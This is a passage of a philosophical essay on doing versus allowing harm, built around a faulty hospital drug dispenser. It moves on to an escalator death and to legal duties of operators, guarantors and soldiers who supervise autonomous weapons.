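By this test, the operator who overrides the cut-out does harm, because the maker provided the cut-out and it was working without her. A different operator might be pinching a patient's tube shut with her fingers and let go to catch another patient who is falling. She merely allows the overdose, because she provided the barrier herself and it needed her continued effort.

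The test gives a stranger result if the operator sets a timer at 10:05 to cut the dispenser's power at 10:14, then changes her mind and cancels it at 10:12. Under the test, she merely allows the next overdose, because she provided the barrier and it had not yet begun to work. Yet cancelling the timer has the same effect as overriding the cut-out. Woollard replaces McMahan's conditions with the question of whom the barrier belongs to. If Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, he withdraws his help and allows Victor to die, but if the car is Victor's, Bob takes away Victor's protection and kills him. Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* that Woollard's later book extends this to barriers belonging to a third party who has legitimately authorised their use to protect the victim. A hospital's cut-out fits this description, and a timer that an operator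 sets on the hospital's behalf probably does too. If so, the operator who cancels the timer does harm, as does the one who overrides the cut-out.

Samuel Rickless thinks that all these removals are allowings, and that the enemy's malice misleads us about the net. His suspicion is reasonable. Experiments by Cushman and colleagues, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people's moral appraisals affect whether they classify conduct as doing or allowing. An operator who overrides the cut-out from spite may therefore seem to do more than one who overrides it to save a second patient. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* responds with two cases with the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from a nearby fire. If he takes his own net from under a stranger, he seems only to refuse help, but if he takes the stranger's net, he seems to kill the stranger.

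Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put the removal of barriers into a separate category, enabling harm. They hold that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. On their view, an operator needs a better reason to override the cut-out than to leave the dispenser alone, and a better reason still to refill it. This position has some appeal for the ward, where overriding a cut-out seems worse than ignoring an alarm, but it leaves open how much worse.

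### Two dispensers with different defaults

Suppose the hospital owns two dispensers that give the same drugs and have the same fault. One runs until someone presses stop, and the other runs only while someone holds down a button. At 10:00 both operators learn of the fault. The first operator sits still, and the second keeps holding down the button. Their patients receive the same overdoses at the same times.

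Foot's view treats the operators differently because the one who sits still refrains from stopping a process that is running without her, while the one with her thumb on the button sustains a process that would otherwise stop.

Jonathan Bennett would distinguish the two cases without mentioning sequences. On his account, a person's conduct is *positively* relevant to a harm if most of the options she had at the time would have avoided it, and *negatively* relevant if the harm would have happened under most of them. The operator beside the press-to-stop dispenser could have read a magazine, paced about or telephoned a friend, and the overdoses would still have happened. Only the few movements that end with a press would have prevented them. The operator of the hold-to-run dispenser could have prevented the overdoses by doing almost anything except keeping her thumb where it was. Bennett means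 his distinction to capture only what underlies talk of doing and allowing, and he accepts that the match is inexact.

Woollard asks whether facts about a person's behaviour are part of the harmful sequence or merely background conditions for it. A fact can be part of a sequence if it is "substantial", and positive facts (facts that something is the case) are substantial. So a person does harm if a chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the victim. For example, her thumb presses the button, the pump runs, and the drug enters the patient. With the press-to-stop dispenser, the relevant fact is that the operator did *not* press the button, which is a negative fact and normally a mere condition.

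Two more cases separate these views more clearly. In one, a colleague is waiting to take over the hold-to-run button as soon as the operator lets go. In the other, the operator knows that a motion sensor would stop the dispenser if she moved at all, and she sits still.

| What the operator does | Foot | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits beside the press-to-stop dispenser | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm, unless her not pressing is contrary to what everyone takes for granted |
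| Holds down the hold-to-run button | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Holds it down while a colleague waits to take over | Does harm | Allows harm | Does harm |
| Sits still when any movement would stop the machine | Allows harm | Does harm | Allows harm |

Bennett's view gives the wrong answer in the case of the waiting colleague. It implies that the operator does not do harm, even though she is holding down the button, because most of what she could have done would still have led to the overdoses once her colleague took her place. Frances Howard-Snyder raised this objection using a case about two assassins, Sassan and Baxter. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* attributes the problem to the assumption that a person does harm only if she makes the difference to whether it happens.

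The motion sensor case resembles one of Warren Quinn's. If Henry stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement by Henry would prevent it. Bennett has to say that Henry's stillness is positively relevant to Bill's death, while most people think that Henry only lets Bill die. Bennett replies that they are relying on a rule of thumb. In ordinary life there are usually many ways for harm to happen while we keep still, so we associate stillness with allowing harm. He imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by not moving. This does seem to be doing harm, so stillness alone cannot show that the operator in the room with the sensor merely allows harm.

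Woollard's classification of the press-to-stop operator depends on people's expectations. A negative fact can also be substantial if it is contrary to what people normally take for granted, which explains how an actor who stays away does harm to his audience. On a ward where people take for granted that an operator will stop a faulty dispenser, her not pressing may be substantial too, and she may be doing harm. On a ward where operators often ignore alarms, she would only be allowing it.

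Blair objects to this dependence on expectations. He imagines a war in which one side often uses bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. Suffocation no longer surprises people there, but whoever sets off such a bomb still kills. Blair's objection is persuasive. If a ward's bad habits could turn doing harm into allowing it, they would lower the standard of justification where patients most needed protection. The same difficulty arose for philosophers who count an omission as a cause only if it breaks a norm.

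### Whether the default should matter

An operator who sits still lets the press-to-stop dispenser keep running but stops the hold-to-run dispenser. The default therefore changes whether she must act to stop the harm or to continue it, not the moral character of a single piece of behaviour. The question is why changing which outcome requires action should affect how much justification she needs.

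Bennett thinks it should not. He suggests that killing usually seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid, and that the two are morally equivalent when they are equally easy to avoid and all else is equal. Pressing a button takes no more effort than releasing one, so the operator of the press-to-stop dispenser cannot claim the leniency that people often show to those who allow harm.

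She might reply that the overdoses would have happened even if she had stayed at home. Bennett thinks this reply is muddled. If she had stayed at home, we would have learned nothing about her conduct from the overdoses. But she was there, she could have prevented them, and they resulted from how she chose to behave.

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that the difference matters. He connects doing harm with negative rights (rights against interference) and allowing harm with positive rights (rights to help), and argues that negative rights must be stronger if a person's body is to belong to him. If others could injure him whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why the stronger rights have to be the negative ones,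 since protecting the upper half of the body more strongly than the lower half would also give people some say over their bodies.

Woollard tries to explain the moral difference between doing and allowing harm with the idea of imposition. When someone does harm, her behaviour imposes on what belongs to the victim. When morality forbids her to allow harm, the victim's needs impose on what belongs to her, because she has to use her body or property to help him. For anything to belong to a person, she needs some protection against both kinds of imposition, so there are constraints against doing harm and permissions to allow it.

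This argument does little to justify the operator of the press-to-stop dispenser in not pressing the button. Pressing it takes a second of her time and uses the hospital's equipment, so it hardly intrudes on her life. Woollard also thinks the permission to allow harm has limits. Blair reports that, for Woollard, one must save a drowning child even at the risk of significant harm to oneself, such as a broken arm, because such emergencies are rare and leave the rescuer in control of her life as a whole.

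The default could matter if stopping the machine were dangerous. Suppose the operator can stop the press-to-stop dispenser only by reaching past a live wire that would probably kill her. Most people would permit her to stay where she is. Suppose instead that the hold-to-run button has a faulty spring, and releasing it would probably kill her. It is much harder to accept that she may go on sending overdoses into her patients to save her own life. Anyone who judges the two cases differently from each other accepts some version of the doctrine. Bennett would have to treat them alike, and a defender of his view could say that the second seems worse only because her thumb on the button makes the killing more vivid.

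When stopping the machine would endanger another patient, such as the one who needs the heart drug, the operator has to weigh his claims too and cannot appeal only to her authority over her own body. Defenders of the doctrine still hold that the danger to him must be greater to justify keeping a thumb on the button than to justify leaving the machine running. But if the dispensers are otherwise identical, it is hard to explain to a patient why his protection should depend on which one the hospital happened to buy.

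### Wanting the machine to keep running

Quinn thinks that a person can sometimes do harm by leaving a machine alone. He starts from the view that someone does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if her most direct contribution is an inaction. If a woman keeps jogging as she watches a man drown, her most direct contribution to his death is her failure to help. Her jogging contributes only because it explains why she did not help.

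Quinn then adds that the relevant action may be that of an object. In his example, you are on a train to rescue five people in imminent danger of death when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. You could stop the train by pulling a cord, but freeing him would take too long for you to save the five. You don't pull the cord, and the train kills him.

On the simple version of Quinn's view, you merely let the man die, because you have not acted. But you control the train, and you want it to go forward because it is taking you to the five. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* quotes Quinn's conclusion that "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue." The train's action therefore counts as your contribution to the man's death, and you kill him, even if you don't want him to die. It is enough that you want the train to make the journey on which it runs him over.

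Suppose you leave the cord alone for an unrelated reason, such as being busy with an injured passenger, and you would not mind if someone else pulled it. The train's motion then no longer serves your purpose. Your most direct contribution to the man's death is your failure to stop the train, so you let him die.

One operator on the ward leaves the dispenser running from 10:00 to 10:40 because she has a quota of doses to meet by the end of her shift. She does not want anyone to receive an overdose, but she wants the machine to keep dispensing and would be annoyed if a nurse pressed stop. By Quinn's test she does harm, although she never touches the dispenser. Another operator leaves hers running for the same forty minutes because she is resuscitating patients, and she would be delighted if a nurse pressed stop. By Quinn's test she allows the overdoses, even though her machine's log would be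 identical to the first operator's.

The test gives less comfortable results for other operators. One leaves the dispenser on to protect the patient who needs the heart drug. Because she wants it to keep running, she does harm under the test, as the rescuer on the train does. Another leaves it on because she cannot be bothered to get up, and would not mind if a nurse switched it off, so she merely allows harm. The conscientious operator therefore needs a stronger justification for leaving the dispenser on than the lazy one does. Quinn could reply that the conscientious operator may have such a justification, whereas the lazy one has none and is more to blame. That reply is consistent, but it makes "doing harm" a poor guide to who behaved worse.

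Woollard agrees with Quinn that one can do harm through an object without moving, but denies that intention decides when this happens. In one of Woollard's cases, a log is rolling down a hill towards my enemy. I could stop it with a large stone, but I want it to hit him, so I leave it alone. I may have acted very badly, but I have not done the harm. Quinn's defenders could answer that I control the log only in the weak sense that I could have blocked it, while the passenger's cord gives him real control over the train. If so, the operator's control over the dispenser is a stronger reason to count the overdoses as harm she did than her wish to meet a quota.

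In Woollard's other case, I am driving a car that skids towards a pedestrian, and I am too scared or distracted to swerve. I do not intend the car to hit him or even to keep going. But most people would say I ran him over, because they treat my car as an extension of my body. If the dispenser is like the car, an operator who freezes in panic at 10:00 also does harm, and so does the one who is busy resuscitating patients.

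In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon raises a more general doubt about why a person's intentions should affect what she may do. He considers someone who could save a patient waiting for medicine but knows that, if this patient dies soon, his organs will save five others. Letting the patient die for this purpose seems wrong, and Scanlon at first finds it appealing to explain this by the intention to use his death. But he knows of no satisfying theoretical explanation of why intending a consequence should differ morally from merely foreseeing it. His doubt does not apply directly to the quota operator, who foresees the overdoses without intending them, but it gives Quinn reason to explain why the operator's interest in keeping the machine running should raise the standard of justification.

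Quinn's test is also hard to apply over forty minutes, because the operator's intention can change. She may care about the quota until 10:20, meet it, and then leave the dispenser on while she talks to a colleague. On Quinn's view, she would do the harm at 10:15 and allow it at 10:30, though her outward behaviour had not changed. Intention might still matter a great deal to how much we blame her, but it seems less suitable for deciding whether she gave her patients the overdoses or let them happen.

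### When allowing is as bad as doing

Some philosophers deny that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally in itself. In 1975, James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to drown his cousin but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels claimed that the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

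The same pair of cases could occur on the ward. An operator who hates a patient holds down the hold-to-run button until he has received a fatal dose. A second operator, who also hates her patient, goes to tamper with the press-to-stop dispenser, finds that the fault is already overdosing him, and watches instead of pressing stop. The second operator seems to deserve no less blame than the first.

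Philosophers have disputed both of Rachels's claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Scott Hill's objection that Jones had a choice between killing and letting die, but Smith did not, because Smith's cousin was not already drowning. Hill imagines a third person who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die, and argues that this person behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Kamm thinks that if killing Smith or Jones could bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If she is right, the two cases differ morally, though intuitions about resurrection are weaker evidence than the ones Rachels began with.

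Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, challenges the step from this pair to all cases. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would make sense if moral factors simply added together, but they may interact in other ways, and one factor may matter only when others are present. Also, if one pair of cases could settle the general question, the case of Bob and his boulder would prove that doing harm is worse, and the case of the two cousins would prove that it is not.

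Quinn's reply is the most useful for thinking about delay. He understands the doctrine as a claim about how much it takes to justify doing or allowing harm. It does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. Quinn compares two rights of privacy. Your right that the police not enter your home without permission is easier to override than your right that ordinary citizens not enter it, because the police may have good reasons that a neighbour could not have. But a police break-in without any such reason is, if anything, morally worse than a break-in by a neighbour. Quinn thinks blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden.

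In the dispenser case too, a patient's claim that the operator stop the machine may be easier to override than his claim that she not inject him with an overdose. The heart drug might be reason enough to override the first claim but not the second. But if she leaves the machine on for no good reason, nothing has overridden either claim, and she can be as much to blame as if she had kept her thumb on the button. "I only let it happen" is relevant when an operator must show that her reason for waiting was good enough, but it does not help her if she had no reason.

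### Machines and the people who use them

In the original cases, a person pushes the boulder or turns the trolley. When a dispenser calculates and delivers an overdose, the immediate source of the harm is a machine. If the overdose were like a lightning strike, no constraint against doing harm would apply, because lightning wrongs nobody. The operator's failure to stop it would then resemble a passer-by's failure to shelter someone from a storm.

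Kamm (2020), as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as human agents can. A constraint that exists because of what the victim is seems to apply whether a person or a machine harms him. Permissions that depend on the agent's personal point of view may not carry over, since a machine without subjective experience has no such point of view. On this argument, the patient still has a claim against being poisoned when a dispenser replaces the nurse, but nobody could defend leaving the dispenser running by appealing to its own point of view.

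Woollard examines who, if anyone, does the harm when an autonomous machine injures somebody. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think that such machines are closer to natural disasters than to agents, because acting for a reason requires conscious states that machines lack. They still think that building a machine to kill a particular person is hardly less wrong than killing her yourself. Christian List holds that machines can have beliefs and desires in the same sense that companies can, and that designing machines that make moral judgments is feasible. Sven Nyholm proposes that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should think of it as collaborating under their supervision. The dispenser fits Nyholm's description, so some of what it does could be attributable to the operator even while she is only watching it.

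In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard thinks we need not settle whether machines are agents before applying constraints to them. She describes a trolley taking an injured passenger to hospital, whose driver can save the passenger only by carrying on and killing a person stuck on the track ahead. It seems clear that he must stop, even though carrying on might require no movement from him. In a variant of one of Kamm's cases, a self-driving car is taking the injured passenger down a narrow road where a pedestrian is stuck. It seems that this car should stop too, which would be hard to explain if constraints against doing harm did not apply to machines.

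It is unclear whether a person does what a self-driving car does. Drivers count as doing what their cars do, but Woollard thinks this is partly a convention, so familiar that we no longer notice it. No such convention exists yet for autonomous machines, and there may be no single correct answer until people adopt one. They would still need good reasons for choosing a particular convention, since it can have bad consequences or stretch the idea of action too far.

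There are reasons for and against treating a dispenser's operator like a driver. She is in charge of the machine, she has the authority to stop it, and patients depend on her to use that authority. But unlike a driver, who steers from moment to moment, she does not choose the doses, and the dispenser's maker may have more influence over them than she does. A convention could also identify the machine with the hospital, or with several people at once.

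If people did treat the operator as a driver, the difference between the two defaults would largely disappear. She would be doing harm by leaving the press-to-stop dispenser on, whether she was thinking about her quota, resuscitating a patient or frozen with fear. She would even have done the harm at 9:50, just as a driver runs someone over when apparently sound brakes fail, though the driver may not be to blame. She could have prevented the overdoses at 10:15, 10:30 and 10:43, and her reason for not doing so would have to be good enough to justify giving them to her patients herself.

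## Why an operator owes more than a passer-by

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

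About a dozen people passed him, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Accounts differ on why the employee came. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes and that the call brought the staff. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services by the time the employee arrived. It adds that the station's inspector had started work at 4:45 and was going through the opening checklist when McCluskey fell.

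Stopping an escalator raises much the same moral question as stopping the dispenser, although an escalator does not select its actions. None of the riders pushed McCluskey or held him down, so at most they allowed the harm, but they still ought to have pressed the button. In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Pressing the button would have taken the riders about a second. They did not need permission either. In a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority said that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button.

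The employee is harder to judge. If the 911 call summoned him, he heard of the accident at most a few minutes before he arrived, and he stopped the escalator when he got there. Unlike the riders, he did not delay, unless he dawdled on the way or could have stopped it from a distance. Any other failure by the staff would have been a failure to watch the escalator. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant cited by Infobae, says the authority breached its duty as a common carrier, a legal standard that requires public transport to take the greatest possible care. The criminal investigation was still open when he gave this opinion.

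Suppose that an inspector and a rider both stand at the foot of the escalator, see the trapped man, and do nothing. Each could press the stop button equally easily. Both behave very badly, but the man's family has a further complaint against the inspector, because looking after the escalator was the inspector's job. McCluskey's mother made both complaints when she said that nobody had stopped to help and asked where the station's staff had been.

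The inspector's duty also covers more than the rider's. A rider who sees someone else reaching for the button can walk on, but the inspector has to make sure that the escalator stops. The inspector should also be looking out for accidents, whereas a rider owes nothing until he comes across one. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach. It would be harsh to blame a rider for ignoring this advice, but an inspector who did not know where the buttons were would be at fault before anyone had fallen.

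The difference grows when stopping the machine takes skill. Perez contrasts the escalator with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process had contained. American federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A visitor who notices a leak at such a plant should tell somebody, but probably should not touch the controls.

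The hospital's gardener is somewhere between the rider and this visitor. He can see a stop button, but he cannot know whether pressing it would cut off another patient's heart drug. If the operator is at her console, he does enough by making sure that she has noticed the alarm. She cannot fulfil her duty by telling someone else, because she is the person others are meant to alert. She has a special duty, one that binds her because of her past conduct, her control of a danger or her role. These grounds often coincide, but not always, and they support different demands.

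### Having switched the machine on

Suppose the operator herself switched on the dispenser at 9:45. If she leaves it running after 10:00, she merely fails to stop it. But by 10:15, something she did half an hour earlier will have poisoned a patient. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual example, Poisoner. This morning Agent put a lethal poison into a teapot that one man drinks from every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him now. Jason Hanna points out that keeping quiet would not itself be a killing. If the man dies, the poisoning will have killed him, and Agent's silence will have let that earlier act become a killing.

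Hanna, in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015), asks how much the fact that Agent poisoned a man should affect what she must do now. In one of his two comparisons, she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, but not both. It seems that she must warn him. If keeping quiet were just another way of allowing harm, she should save the five instead, since it is normally better to allow one death than five.

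In the other comparison, five people are about to drink from the teapot. Agent can reach them only by driving along a narrow mountain path, and an unconscious man is lying across it. It seems impermissible for her to drive over him. But if letting herself have killed were as bad as killing, she should do so, because she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five.

So letting oneself have done harm seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm, and easier to justify than doing it. Anyone who thinks the difference between doing and allowing matters has to explain why what Agent did earlier counts for something now, and why it counts for less than what she does now.

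Ingmar Persson doubts that they can. In his example, a woman feels a spasm starting in her finger, which is on the trigger of a gun. If she does not suppress the spasm, the gun will kill someone. She would be letting herself kill, without intending to. Persson argues that a defender must give special weight either to what a person is doing at present or to the difference between her own agency and everything outside it. He finds the first mysterious. He finds the second self-indulgent, since a person who cares about rights should worry about everyone's violations of them, not especially her own. He also does not see how it could matter morally whether a twitch happens inside or outside someone's body.

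Charlotte Unruh partly answers this in *Letting Climate Change*. She says cases like Poisoner are less contrived than they look, because climate change has the same structure. People who have already emitted carbon dioxide must decide whether to prevent the damage their emissions will otherwise do. She thinks such cases belong to a larger group in which a person is related to one harm in more than one way. She would treat letting oneself do harm as a nonstandard case of allowing harm, and add a separate argument for why a person's own agency matters. This makes the middle position less puzzling, because it involves two considerations, but it does not answer Persson until someone supplies the separate argument.

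Perhaps Agent owes the warning to the man she poisoned. Someone who breaks a bottle on a footpath has to pick up the glass, and it would be odd to call her self-indulgent for picking up her own glass first, since she does it for the people who walk there rather than to keep her record clean. Such a debt would explain both of Hanna's comparisons. A debtor may have to repay her creditor before giving money to five people in need, but she may not rob a stranger to do so. Likewise, Agent has to put the man she poisoned ahead of the five swimmers, but she may not save her victims at the expense of the man on the path.

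Unlike Agent, the operator did nothing wrong when she switched on a machine that seemed sound. If Agent had made the tea from a tin that somebody else had mislabelled, she would still have to warn the man once she found out. But it is much less clear that she would have to warn him if that meant letting the five swimmers drown. Some of the force of Hanna's first comparison may therefore come from Agent's malice, and an operator who started a machine innocently may owe her patients less than a poisoner owes her victim.

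English criminal law imposes a duty to act on people who innocently start a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He had not started the fire deliberately, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock held that a person who realises he has created a danger can be guilty if he fails to take the steps within his power to counteract it. Miller could have called the fire brigade instead of fighting the fire himself.

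An earlier case, *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), reached a similar result by different reasoning. Fagan drove his car onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and left it there for a while after the policeman told him to move. The court assumed that an assault requires an act, and Fagan seemed only to have failed to drive off. Two of the three judges treated the episode as a single continuing act, which became criminal when Fagan decided to leave the car where it was. The third judge, Bridge, dissented. He thought Fagan had done nothing once the car stopped, because it stayed on the foot by its own weight.

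Bridge's objection has some force in the ward case. If switching on the machine at 9:45 counts as an act that continues until 10:45, the operator is still acting while she drinks her coffee at 10:20. That is a very broad idea of an act, especially when the machine calculates each dose separately. The judges in *Miller* also considered a continuing-act theory, but Lord Diplock preferred to speak of a responsibility to deal with the danger, partly because a jury would find it easier to follow. His approach suits the dispenser better because an accuser can admit that the operator merely omitted to press the button and still explain why she is answerable for the omission.

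In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal extended the idea to people who only contribute to a danger. A woman obtained heroin for her half-sister, who injected it and showed signs of an overdose. The woman stayed with her but did not call for medical help, and the half-sister died. The court held that someone who contributed to a situation normally has a duty to take reasonable steps once she knows, or ought to know, that it has become life-threatening.

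None of this applies to an operator who inherited her machine. Suppose a colleague switched the dispenser on at 9:45, handed it over at 9:55 and went home. The new operator then waits the same forty minutes before stopping it. She did not create the danger or contribute to it. Yet the patients would find it very strange if she defended the delay by saying that someone else had switched the machine on. Her duty to stop it seems just as strong as if she had switched it on herself.

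Because the colleague started the machine, she has a stronger reason to answer if someone rings her at home at 10:05 for the override code than an equally well-informed employee who had nothing to do with it. But having started a machine should carry little weight when an operator has to choose between patients. Suppose an operator is in charge of two faulty dispensers and can reach only one in time. The one she switched on is about to overdose one patient, and the one she inherited is about to overdose five. If Hanna's first comparison applied here, the operator would have to save the one. Most people would tell her to save the five, because she is in charge of both machines and owes all six patients the same protection.

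### Being in control of a danger

The case of the inherited machine is easier to handle under German criminal law. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, a person who fails to avert a harmful result can be punished only if she was legally responsible for ensuring that it did not occur, and only if her omission is equivalent to causing it by an act. German lawyers call a person with this legal responsibility a guarantor. The court may reduce her sentence because the offence was an omission.

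The code does not list the guarantors, so courts and scholars have had to identify them. Many follow a division that goes back to Armin Kaufmann. Some guarantors protect particular people against every kind of danger, as parents protect their children. Others protect everyone against a particular danger, such as a dog, a building site or a machine. A dispenser's operator belongs to the second group. She must protect anyone connected to her machine from the dangers it poses, but she need not protect patients from infections or from falling out of bed.

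German courts also recognise guarantors who created a danger, as Miller did, but generally require that the earlier conduct breached a duty. An operator who made every proper check before switching the dispenser on might therefore not be a guarantor on this ground. She would still be one because she controls the machine, and so would the operator who took it over at 9:55.

The passer-by has a lighter duty. Section 323c of the same code requires everyone to help in an accident if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. A stranger who walks past commits an offence with a maximum penalty of one year in prison, even if the victim dies, whereas a guarantor who knowingly lets the victim die can be guilty of killing him. So in Germany the riders at Davis could have been prosecuted for failing to help, but not for McCluskey's death. Most US states impose no general duty to rescue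 strangers.

Perhaps the best moral reason for this legal distinction is that an operator's control of a machine usually excludes other people. Visitors cannot enter the room where the dispenser's console stands, nurses do not have the password, and patients cannot inspect the pump. They have to leave the machine to the operator, so it is fair to require her to deal with what they cannot reach. She is also better placed to know about the danger, since the warnings appear on her screen and not on theirs. A further reason is that someone who keeps a dangerous thing for her own benefit should not leave the risk to others, but this applies more to the hospital than to an operator on an hourly wage.

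The history of escalator stop buttons supports the point about keeping people out. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Until then, the authority had a heavier duty to watch the escalators itself, because its silence made it harder for anyone else to help.

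An authority can also make its own task easier by helping others to act. After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped someone else. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead pressed the emergency stop, and that the fallen rider suffered a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, though one rider's response is not much evidence for it. The authority still had to watch the escalator itself, because a station can be nearly empty at five in the morning.

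An operator decides whether the machine runs, who may approach it and when it starts again. The riders at Davis lacked this control, although each of them could have stopped the escalator. If the ability to press stop were enough for a guarantor's duty, every passer-by near a button would be a guarantor. The operator's control does not have to be legitimate. A thief who steals the dispenser and runs it in his garage has no authority over it, but he still has a guarantor's duty to stop it if it starts poisoning people, which someone who glanced in from the street would not have.

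Control also comes in degrees. If the dispenser's maker can shut it down remotely, or a supervisor has to approve every stop, the operator has only part of the control. That affects how blame is shared, but she still has a duty to do what she can with the control she has.

### Having accepted the post

The operator also agreed to do a job. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English railway company employed Pittwood to keep the gate shut at a level crossing whenever a train was due. He opened it for a cart, forgot to close it, and went to lunch. A train hit another cart and killed a man. Pittwood's lawyers argued that he owed a duty only to the railway company, because his contract was with the company. The judge rejected this, and Pittwood was convicted of manslaughter. An operator similarly has a contract with the hospital and none with the patients, but the purpose of that contract is to keep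 patients safe.

Accepting a job can create obligations to strangers because other people change their behaviour in response. Once an operator is on duty, nurses stop checking each dose by hand and the hospital does not look for anyone else to watch the machine. Patients lie still and let it inject them. If she then ignores the alarm, the patients are less protected than if there had been no operator, because the nurses would have kept checking. No one has dropped a precaution because of the gardener.

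Babcock's view is that liability for an omission must rest on an earlier act, such as accepting the shift. This is a problem when a replacement would have waited just as long, because accepting the shift then made no difference to the harm. The problem disappears if acceptance matters because it creates the operator's duty, not because it causes the harm. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer cannot excuse himself by proving that the other applicants for his job would have done the same, because he took on the duty to save swimmers when he accepted the job.

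A person can take on an operator's duty without a contract. Suppose a nurse offers to watch the machine while the operator gets coffee, and the alarm goes off two minutes later. The nurse now has a duty she did not have before she offered, because the operator left relying on her promise. While the operator is out of reach, the nurse may even owe more than the operator does. But if the operator knew that the nurse did not know how to stop the machine, the operator has not really handed over the duty and should not have left.

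Employers also set the limits of a job. A hospital could write a job description that has the operator monitor the dispenser but forbids her to stop it without a pharmacist's approval. If her duty came only from the role, she could fulfil it by ringing the pharmacist and waiting for an answer while the overdoses continued. This seems wrong if the button is in front of her and she can see that patients are being poisoned. Her control of the machine, and the ordinary duty to rescue that she shares with the gardener, do not depend on the job description. The role adds to what she already owes, and an employer cannot use it to take that away.

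### When failing to stop a weapon is a crime

Soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons have both the role and the control. In a 2023 article, summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), the legal researcher Marta Bo asks when failing to stop such a weapon is a war crime. The example is a weapon programmed to attack a military target, such as a tank, that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Whoever launched it may have intended nothing unlawful, but a soldier may be watching as it heads for the bus and be able to stop it.

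Bo applies a doctrine called commission by omission, under which a person can be guilty of a crime they did not directly commit if they had a duty to stop it and failed to. The institute's example is someone who sees a person drowning and chooses not to save them, although it would be easy. This example leaves out the duty, which is the most important part. In many legal systems, a lifeguard would be responsible for the death, but a stranger on the bank would not. The doctrine therefore does not make every witness to an unlawful attack guilty of it.

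The prosecution would first have to show that the soldier had a *legal duty* to act. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those involved to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. It also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to fulfil a duty to act. Bo examines whether such duties bind the individual users of a weapon as well as their states and armed forces. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes this harder to establish because it has a rule on commanders who fail to control their forces but no general rule on crimes by omission.

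The soldier must also have had the *capacity* to act. Bo treats control as the basic justification for this kind of responsibility, including the ability to supervise the weapon, intervene in its operation, and halt it. If the weapon is two seconds from the bus and takes ten seconds to respond to a command, the soldier can no longer prevent the strike, even if she sees it coming. She is like the dispenser's operator at 10:40, except that the operator could have prevented the last overdose by pressing earlier, while the soldier may never have had the chance.

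Finally, she must have been at *fault* in the way the crime requires. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Under the Statute, a person knows of a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A soldier who recognises the bus on her screen, has thirty seconds to call off the weapon and leaves it running would probably meet this standard, but one who believes the vehicle is an army lorry would not. The Protocol's grave breaches require wilful conduct, which many commentators take to include recklessness. Carelessness alone is not enough under either treaty.

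The moral duty is broader than the legal one. A soldier who dozes off at her screen while an autonomous weapon approaches a bus lacks the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires, but she has still failed the people on the bus, because it was her job to stay awake and watch.

If guilt requires the capacity to act, an army that builds a weapon nobody can call back ensures that nobody can be guilty of failing to call it back. Bo accepts that human control is a precondition for holding people to account in these cases, and argues for an additional treaty obligation to maintain it. Even without a new treaty, someone who releases a weapon knowing that she will not be able to stop it is morally responsible for giving up that control, much as the driver with epilepsy is responsible for choosing to drive.

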